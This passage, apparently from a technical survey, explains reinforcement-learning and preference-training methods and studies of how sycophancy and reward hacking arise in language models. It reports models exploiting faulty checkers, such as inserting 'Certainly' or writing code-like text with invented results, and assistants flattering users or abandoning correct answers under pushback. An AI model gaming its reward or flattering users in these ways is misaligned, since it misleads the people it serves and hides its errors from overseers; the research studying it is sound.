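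*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) instead weights whole problems, giving more weight to those the model seldom solves. In one version, every wrong answer has an advantage of −1, regardless of how the model's other answers to the same problem score. When the model started with almost no skill at an arithmetic puzzle, two of these weightings brought it to about 80% success, compared with 74% for the standard methods. The weighting made no meaningful difference for models that had already learned to reason from worked examples.

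### Answers from an older policy

In the experiments so far, the policy learned mostly from answers it had just written. Large training systems often generate answers on separate machines, and the policy may have changed several times before an update uses them. Several papers support using weaker negative feedback in this case.

The best-known proposal is AsymRE, a method by Arnal and colleagues (2025) at Meta. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes it, AsymRE lowers the baseline below the group's average score. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. With the usual baseline of 0.5, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Lowering the baseline to 0.4 changes them to +0.6 and −0.4. In general, lowering it by $\delta$ gives

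$$(r - \bar r + \delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = (r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \delta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The last term makes every sampled answer more likely, whatever its score. If the current policy generated the answers, the term's effect averages to zero, like that of any constant reward. If an older policy generated them, the term pulls the current policy back toward the older one.

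Penalising old mistakes is also less useful. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) argues that failures from a different policy are not especially useful to learn from. The current policy may have stopped making them, in which case further penalties only redistribute probability among its other answers. *ASymPO* (2026) identifies a related source of instability. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but the loss also depends on each answer's probability under the current policy, so old answers can make the positive and negative terms unequal.

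The evidence for a lower baseline is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4% across seven mathematics tests when both were trained on outdated answers. AsymRE did better on four tests and worse on three, including both years of the difficult AIME competition.

### Preference pairs and single ratings

Negative feedback can also move probability to the wrong place when a model learns from preference labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

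$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy may depart from it. Only the difference between the two terms counts. The loss falls if the preferred answer becomes more likely, but it also falls if both answers become less likely and the rejected one drops further. Researchers call a fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement.

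The preferred answer can lose probability because the two answers share parameters. Suppose the blogger's chatbot may write a gentle correction (30%), a blunt correction (30%) or a flattering reply (40%), and a rater who sees only the two corrections prefers the gentle one. Suppose also that one internal setting raises the logit of the gentle correction by one point and that of the blunt correction by two, and leaves flattery unchanged. DPO can widen the difference between the corrections by turning this setting down. Lowering it by one unit changes the probabilities to about 20% for the gentle correction, 7% for the blunt one and 73% for flattery. The loss goes down as intended, even though the flattering reply gains the probability that both corrections lose. The effect is usually smaller in real models, which have many settings that could separate the two corrections. The risk is greatest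 when the two answers are very similar, and developers can reduce it by adding a term that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. It learns from ratings of single answers as good or bad, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Its name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose theory of decisions treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If $u = \beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how much more likely an answer has become, and $z$ is a reference level based on how far the policy as a whole has moved, the losses are

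$$\text{good answer: } \lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(u - z)] \qquad \text{bad answer: } \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(z-u)]$$

For a given $z$, the loss on a good answer falls only if that answer becomes more likely, so making a bad answer less likely can't compensate for making a good one less likely. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the strength of positive and negative feedback separately. If users leave 900 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, equal weights give positive feedback nine times the total effect of negative feedback at the start of training. Setting $\lambda_U$ to nine times $\lambda_D$ makes the two effects equal. This corrects for how often users approve, but if they gave the thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained with KTO will still learn to flatter.

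### When the checker is wrong

Programs that check answers make mistakes too. Some reject a correct formula written in an unexpected form, and tests for code may miss a bug. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. It also cites work in which language models used as checkers approved between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

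When a policy learns from groups of eight answers, a group provides no signal if the checker gives all eight the same verdict. If the checker approves a share $q$ of all answers, the probability of this is $q^8 + (1-q)^8$.

| Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gap | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 5 points | 54% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 54% |
| 95% | 5% | 90 points | 0.8% |

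A checker that approves nearly everything and one that rejects nearly everything waste the same share of groups and are equally bad at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When the lenient checker rejects one answer in a group, that answer gets a large negative advantage even though there is a one-in-three chance that it was right. The chance of error is the same when the strict checker approves one answer.

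Rad and colleagues show that if errors are random within each class of answer, the gap, which statisticians call Youden's index $J$, determines the direction of learning. In their model of GRPO with large groups, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. This difference is about 0.19 for the first two checkers and 1.8 for the third. If the gap is positive, the model eventually learns to answer correctly, though more slowly than it would without errors. If the gap is zero, the model learns nothing. If it is negative, as with a checker that approves 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the model eventually stops giving right answers. In experiments on Python programming with artificial errors, the direction of learning reversed near $J = 0$, as predicted.

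False rejections do more harm late in training. The share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ over training time $t$ if the checker approves every right answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes rejects right ones.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) also found that training can tolerate many random errors. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks and reversed every test result for a group of answers with a set probability. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% from clean training, although the 95% interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Reversing a group's results reverses its advantages, so reversing groups with probability $p$ multiplies the average signal by $1-2p$,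 which keeps its direction as long as $p < 1/2$. At a fixed rate of 10%, errors in the results for individual answers or tests did more damage than reversing whole groups, though most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that RLVR is so robust to noise. It argues that the "noisy" data in earlier tests still contained correct annotations, and repeats the tests on six models with re-verified data.

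If developers know the error rates, they can adjust the scores. Cai and colleagues replace a verdict $\tilde R$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the rate of false approvals and $\rho_1$ the rate of false rejections. The adjusted score averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. For the accurate checker in the table, an approval becomes 1.06 and a rejection −0.06. For the lenient one they become 2 and −18, so a single mistaken rejection can swamp many correct verdicts. The adjustment also has no effect if GRPO then standardises the scores as usual, because it only shifts and stretches them, so Cai and colleagues bypass that step.

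Their second correction needs only the rate of false rejections, $\rho_1$, which they estimate by having another model recheck a sample of rejected answers. It gives each approved answer a weight of $\rho_1$ and each rejected answer a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$. If $\rho_1$ is 5%, the weights are +0.05 and −0.95, which is close to training on penalties alone. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved training on mathematics and the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

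Both corrections assume that a checker makes errors at the same rate whatever the answer looks like. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the errors follow a pattern a model can learn. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built faults into the checker. When it rejected correct answers that used a common way of marking formulas, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. False approvals did lasting damage; when the checker accepted near misses, it was approving almost every wrong answer by about the fiftieth update, and the model stopped improving.

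The worst results came from a checker that approved every right answer and any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound working and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When it was "python", the model began to write code-like text followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The checker never approved wrong answers more often than right ones. But if careful working is right 70% of the time, its average reward is 0.7, while code-like text containing the word always gets 1. Training therefore favours the code-like text, even though few answers may contain the word at first. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would follow.

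Errors in real tests may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of the 2,821 programs flagged as wrongly approved were incorrect. Yet after 400 updates, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new tasks than the one trained on the stricter tests, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

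This is probably because each weak test accepted particular wrong programs for one task, so the model had no general trick to learn. The rate of false approvals did not grow during training, and untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests. The weak spots were easy to locate before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This count closely tracked where false approvals later occurred (rank correlation 0.80).

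## How agreement with the user entered human preference labels

Errors in an automatic checker do the most damage when they follow a pattern the model can learn. Human raters can make patterned errors too, for instance if they tend to choose answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for this tendency in preference labels that Anthropic published.

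"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first tested how common sycophancy was in five 2023 assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and criticised it more when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right. Claude 2 could identify a poem as John Donne's, but explained it as Sylvia Plath's when the user credited it to her. Developers had trained all five assistants on human preferences, so the preference labels were an obvious possible cause.

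### What predicts a rater's choice

Each record in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset holds a conversation, two possible replies and a rater's choice, but no reason for the choice. To infer the reasons, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features. It judged, for example, which reply was more truthful, more polite or funnier, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. A feature $\phi_i$ is +1 if reply A has more of it, −1 if reply B does and 0 if they are similar. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

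$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, except that the score gap is a sum of named features, each with a weight $\alpha_i$. The regression is Bayesian. It starts from an assumption about the weights (here, that each is probably close to zero) and updates it with the data to give a range of plausible values for each weight. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (72%).

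Matching the user's beliefs had the largest effect, raising a reply's chance of being chosen by the rater from 50% to about 56% with everything else equal. Next came an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and truthfulness, in that order. A 56% chance corresponds to a weight of 0.24. If truthfulness raises the chance to 54%, a weight of 0.16, then a reply that agrees with the user but is less truthful is chosen with probability $\sigma(0.24 - 0.16)$, or 52%. Labels like these reward both honesty and agreement, but give almost no guidance when the two conflict, as they do for the blogger with the wrong sum.

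The ranking is less certain than the general finding. Sharma and colleagues refitted the model without a sixth of the data, and again without one feature. Matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top in every check, but an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some. The top entry also combines two features, agreement with stated beliefs and agreement with implied ones, while each of the others is a single feature.

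A larger problem is that GPT-4 had to judge agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" together. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a rater is right to choose a vegetarian recipe, but that choice also counts as agreement with the user. The six points therefore include both good service and sycophancy. The estimated effect of truthfulness may also be too low, because GPT-4 probably missed some factual errors, and mistakes in measuring a feature usually shrink its estimated weight.

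### Persuasive falsehoods against corrections

In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and prepared three kinds of reply to a user who states one. A bare correction says only that the claim seems wrong, while a full correction explains why. The sycophantic reply argues that the user is right. To make it persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

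The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence of a preference for sycophancy, because the bare correction was a one-line dismissal, which is a poor answer compared with a well-written paragraph. The full correction usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply. But on the hardest of eight difficulty levels, where Claude 2 was most inclined to treat the claim as true, the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

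Five crowd workers without internet access then compared the full correction with the sycophantic reply in each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers had not stated the mistaken beliefs themselves, and users who rate replies to their own claims may have a stronger reason to favour agreement.

The test was harsher than ordinary use because the researchers selected the sycophantic replies, but not the corrections, for persuasiveness. Some of the supposed misconceptions are also debatable, such as the claims in the hardest level that learning a foreign language improves critical thinking and that there is strong evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some items may be true, so part of the 45% may not be error.

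### What selection did to truthfulness

A reward model that sometimes favours falsehoods can still make answers more truthful on average. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to reply sycophantically, drew 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. Selecting replies this way reduced sycophancy, but about 75% of the selected replies to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. At least one truthful reply was available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions, but in two-thirds of those cases the reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher.

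The researchers also tried best-of-N with a model that had no instruction to flatter, using the reward model to choose among up to 32 replies. This made the chosen reply less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem. But the same reward model chose even less sycophantic replies when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asks for honesty. The reward model could evidently distinguish honest replies to some extent, but gave honesty too little weight by default.

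During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to match its praise to the user's tastes and to repeat wrong attributions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when optimisation enlarges a bias in the labels.

### Whether sycophancy comes from preference training

Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that large pretrained models, which have learned only to continue text, tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in 2023 in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and further training to follow instructions increased it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when the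 pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez and colleagues' tests on them.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this dispute and attributes part of it to how researchers measure sycophancy. Most studies count how often a model changes its answer, which depends on both how strongly the user's claim shifts the model and how far ahead its original answer was. Suppose a user's suggestion adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a wrong option. A base model whose correct answer leads by 1 will switch, while a trained model whose correct answer leads by 4 will not. The trained model appears less sycophantic, although the suggestion shifted both models equally.

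Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contained a claim about the answer, every base model already gave it weight, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly kept this ordering. In ten comparisons between kinds of claim, repeated across model families and datasets, the difference had the same direction in base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

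Models' tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. After a model answered correctly, the researchers replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving an argument or an alternative answer. The base models almost never abandoned their most confident answers, while the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of theirs. When the user instead named a wrong option, models with further training switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence appeared before the question.

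Preference training is not always the cause of a model's habit of agreeing with the user. The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, whereas in the OLMo 2 family the habit grew at each stage. Human labels may still have contributed indirectly, because some of Tülu 3's example answers came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. Recent base models may also have picked up the habits of earlier chatbots from transcripts on the web.

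The results may not carry over to longer replies, because only three of the base models could be tested in conversation and the method reads only a single answer letter. Still, they fit what Sharma and colleagues saw in Claude 2. Labels that consistently favoured accuracy should have trained sycophancy out, so the labels can be at fault even if they did not create it.

### People and reward models on flattery, length and vagueness

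A reward model's preferences can also differ from those of the raters it is supposed to imitate. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they built 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. The questions for the sycophancy pairs expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

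A language model made each pair by rewriting an answer to be more agreeable, then rewriting that version to remove the agreeable language. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effect of agreeable language from the effect of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models also judged the same pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often people and reward models each preferred the altered answer, and how often a reward model's choice contradicted the human majority. The overall rates can match even when the individual choices differ. For example, if people and a reward model each prefer the agreeable answer in 50 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, they disagree on all 100.

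On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They also disagreed with people on most of the pairs testing vagueness. On flattery, the reward models chose the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, but the general-purpose judges chose it in about 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore add a bias toward agreement that the human labels did not have.

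The reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but the human majorities on the sycophancy pairs were themselves weak. The numbers of unanimous verdicts in the table below are calculated from the published agreement rates. The table leaves out pairs without a clear majority. Its last two columns show the effect of an attempted fix, in percentage points.

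| Feature | Pairs on which all three raters agreed | Change in mismatch after repair | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 56 of 98 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 29 of 91 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 14 of 89 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| List formatting | 40 of 95 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | 19 of 85 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

For sycophancy, all three raters agreed on 22% of pairs. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would agree on 25%, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie, as these raters could. The votes therefore show no sign of a shared preference, though 85 pairs are too few to rule out a modest one. Even an excellent reward model would show a large mismatch with majority votes this close to chance. The vagueness figures are more reliable, but those raters were three of the researchers, judging technical answers in their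 own field.

### Repair with counterfactual examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the mismatch to the training labels. In a sample of the data, when only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. To counter such habits, the researchers added counterfactual examples, made from pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original choice as the label. Further training on these pairs should teach a reward model not to score answers higher for having the feature.

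The average mismatch fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. As the table shows, the drop came mainly from lower mismatch on vagueness and jargon. The mismatch for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although the interval is also consistent with no change. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models had already favoured agreeable answers less often than people did.

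The way the examples were built may also limit what a reward model learns from them. Flattery was added to the answer that had already lost to the other one, so the model can often rank the new pair correctly without reacting to the flattery. If it already gives the right choice a 90% probability, training on the label moves the score gap only a fifth as far as it would at 50%. Pairs made from one answer, with and without flattery, would better isolate the effect of flattery.

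A lower mismatch means that the reward model matches raters' choices more closely, which is useful when raters reject vague answers. But if they are as willing to choose a flattering answer as a neutral one, a reward model that penalises flattery may give better-calibrated feedback despite a higher mismatch.

### Why more labels cure only random error

When raters disagree, developers can collect more votes, and Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to improve a reward model. Extra votes make a label more reliable only if each rater is more likely than not to pick the better answer. If raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%. But if a persuasive falsehood leaves each rater with only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 32% of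 the time, and a majority of 25 only 15%.

The experiments with faulty checkers show a similar contrast in training between random and systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites earlier research on neural networks that found the same difference for label errors.

They describe a systematic error with a simple formula. If $p_0$ is the probability that unaffected raters prefer an answer, and something shifts that probability by $\delta$ in a fraction $f$ of the labels, the dataset as a whole will show

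$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

A minority of affected labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose unaffected raters prefer the flattering answer 49% of the time, and a fifth of the labels come from conditions that raise this by 15 points. The flattering answer will then win 52% of comparisons in the dataset, and its fitted score relative to the other answer will rise from −0.04 to +0.08, putting it ahead. As in the blogger's case, more labels would only make the wrong order look more certain.

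Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, which reduces the value of each extra label. In groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 between members, each rater adds only $1/(1 + 199 \times 0.1)$, or about a twentieth, of an independent opinion, so a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation is an illustrative guess, as no one has measured it directly for RLHF raters. Correlated errors make the shift harder to measure precisely but do not change its size. High agreement between raters does not rule out a shift, because a shared bias can make them agree more.

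### Auditing the rater's own state

In a July 2026 proposal, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to prefer replies that comfort the user immediately and postpone advice. This bias could arise even when the user has expressed no belief. The strain might come from rating distressing conversations or from other tasks, such as labelling violent material. But most public evidence of such strain concerns content moderators, and much less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

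An audit would look for preferences that drift during a work session or change at the same time among raters in one group. It would have to account for changes in topic, rater instructions and the model that writes the answers. Stable preferences after these adjustments would count against the hypothesis. Datasets often include the time of each label, but they seldom reliably record who made it or what that person had seen before. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters favor unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content, requires records that only developers and their contractors hold.

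Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested the idea on data. The 30 September 2026 version of their paper proposes a pilot in which three successive versions of Tülu 3 would answer 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others purely factual. The researchers would measure, among other things, how early each reply validates the user's feelings and how much of it offers advice.

The pilot can show only whether these measurements are reliable and whether they differ between prompts and versions. It cannot link a comforting style to tired raters, partly because GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons used in Tülu 3's preference training. To test that link, researchers would need raters' own records or a controlled experiment comparing people's choices under neutral and stressful conditions. The experiment would require ethical review.

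## How training enlarges a small bias in the labels

Even if raters only slightly favour responses that agree with the user, a policy trained on their labels can end up agreeing with users much more often than it did before training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when this happens. They first derive how training on a given set of scores changes a policy, then show how the scores depend on the labels.

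In one of their test prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and wrongly guesses that it can. Suppose that before preference training, the policy agrees with this mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Suppose also that the reward model gives every agreeing answer a score of 1.0 and every correcting answer 0.5.

### How scores reweight the answers

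With the usual penalty on drift from the base policy, which here means the model as it was just before preference training, the policy that best balances score against drift has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its score $r$. The number $Z$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. The optimisation pressure is $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty on drift.

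At pressure 1, an agreeing answer has weight $e^{1} = 2.718$ and a correcting one has weight $e^{0.5} = 1.649$. Multiplying by the original shares gives $0.3 \times 2.718 = 0.815$ for agreement and $0.7 \times 1.649 = 1.154$ for correction, so the policy now agrees 41% of the time. At pressure 4 it agrees 76% of the time. The middle column of the table shows this policy, and the other two columns use the same scores but start from different rates of agreement.

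| Pressure | Starting at 1% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 41% | 94% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 54% | 96% |
| 4 | 7% | 76% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Real scores vary within each group, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one, let $p$ be the base policy's rate of agreement, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. Then

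$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where the covariance is over answers drawn from the base policy. It is positive when agreeing answers have larger weights on average than correcting ones, and agreement rises in exactly those cases. For the example at pressure 1, the formula gives $0.21 \times 1.069 / 1.969$, or 11 percentage points, which matches the rise from 30% to 41%.

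The factor $p(1-p)$ explains why a policy that almost always gives the same answer hardly changes at first. The factor is 0.21 for a policy that agrees 30% of the time but only about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. As the first column of the table shows, starting with a policy that almost always gives the right answer only delays the change. A policy avoids the change only if it never writes an agreeing answer, because reweighting cannot produce answers that the base policy never gives.

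The policy's answer also has to be firm on the prompt as the user wrote it, including any mistake or objection. Yao and colleagues found that models with firm answers to the plain question often still changed them later in a conversation. When the user replied with a wrong option, OLMo 2 switched to it on all of its firmest answers after each stage of further training, and the released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models switched on nearly all of theirs.

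### Weak and strong pressure

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is approximately $1 + \beta r$, so the average weights differ only through the average scores. Agreement then changes by about

$$\beta\,p(1-p) \times \text{reward gap}$$

where the reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. In the example the gap is 0.5, so a pressure of 0.1 adds about one percentage point. Under weak pressure, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the sign of the gap.

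Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose that agreeing answers still score 1.0, but one correction in ten is superb and scores 2.3 while the rest score 0.3. Corrections still average 0.5, so the gap between the averages is still 0.5. At pressure 1, agreement rises from 30% to 34%. At pressure 4, it falls to 2%, because superb corrections now make up nearly all the policy's answers. Conversely, strong pressure may make the policy more sycophantic even when the reward model prefers corrections on average, if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

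Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. The rule for it is

$$\text{change in agreement} = N\,\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,U^{N-1})$$

where $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ shrinks towards zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so it favours high scores much as $e^{\beta r}$ does. In the original example every agreeing answer outscores every correction, so the selected answer is a correction only if all $N$ draws are corrections. The best of two agrees 51% of the time, the best of four 76% and the best of eight 94%.

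Unlike the reweighting formula, best-of-N selection depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If agreeing answers scored 0.51 and corrections 0.50, the best of four would still agree 76% of the time, whereas training at pressure 4 would raise agreement only from 30% to 31%. Real reward models give the two groups overlapping scores, so a tiny gap between their averages changes few rankings and best-of-N has less effect.

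### How labels produce the gap

Only a mixed pair, with one agreeing answer and one correction, directly compares the two groups. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, and average them over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. This average equals the reward gap if the Bradley–Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly and labels are unlimited.

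Raters therefore need to prefer agreement only 62% of the time to produce a gap of 0.5. In the example, training at pressure 4 then raises agreement from 30% to 76%. Sharma and colleagues' estimates suggested that raters would choose an agreeable but less truthful reply 52% of the time, a gap of 0.08. At the same pressure, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to 37%.

This bias favours whatever the user believes rather than one side of a debate. If half the users in a dataset think a policy proposal is wise and half think it foolish, raters may prefer the answer that agrees with the user in both halves. Balancing the opinions in the prompts would therefore not remove the bias.

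Counting how often agreement wins can give a misleading idea of the gap. Suppose that the corrections are all alike and that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Its average win rate is

$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 1\% = 54\%$$

but the average log-odds are

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) = -0.09$$

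If the absurd answer loses to a correction 99% of the time, the reward model has to score it 4.6 points lower. That difference outweighs nine narrow wins, so the overall gap is negative and agreement falls under weak pressure.

But in this example, "weak" means a pressure below about 0.1. At pressure 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, because training has almost eliminated the absurd answers and the remaining agreeing answers all outscore the corrections. Shapira and colleagues used pressures from 1 to 100 when they computed average weights for real reward models. The average log-odds are the right statistic for the first small step of training, but in this case the plain win rate better predicts the result of longer training.

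Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If raters' preferences came from fixed scores, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to the log-odds of A over C. In the paper's constructed example of four answers, they don't. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mainly because one agreeing answer beats one correction 98% of the time, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

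Such reversals are impossible when the average log-odds are large compared with the model's errors. Suppose all actual and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are off by two percentage points on average. Then average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee a positive gap. The log-odds would average 0.22 if raters chose agreement about 56% of the time in every mixed pair.

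### Raters who write their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and think the answer is correct.

If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds any belief sincerely stated in it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent raters.

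The difference could be large. Suppose that people who hold the mistaken belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If prompt writers do the rating, the gap is 1.39. If independent raters do it and a fifth share the belief, they choose the agreeing answer 48% of the time and the gap is −0.08. Replacing the prompt writer helps much less if most independent raters believe that muscle turns into fat. If 60% do, they still choose the agreeing answer 64% of the time.

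Testing the conjecture would require prompt writers and independent raters to judge the same pairs of answers. Comparing two existing datasets would not be enough, because people who rate their own conversations may also ask different questions.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set to see how common positive gaps are. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, as in the question about muscle. In others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?"

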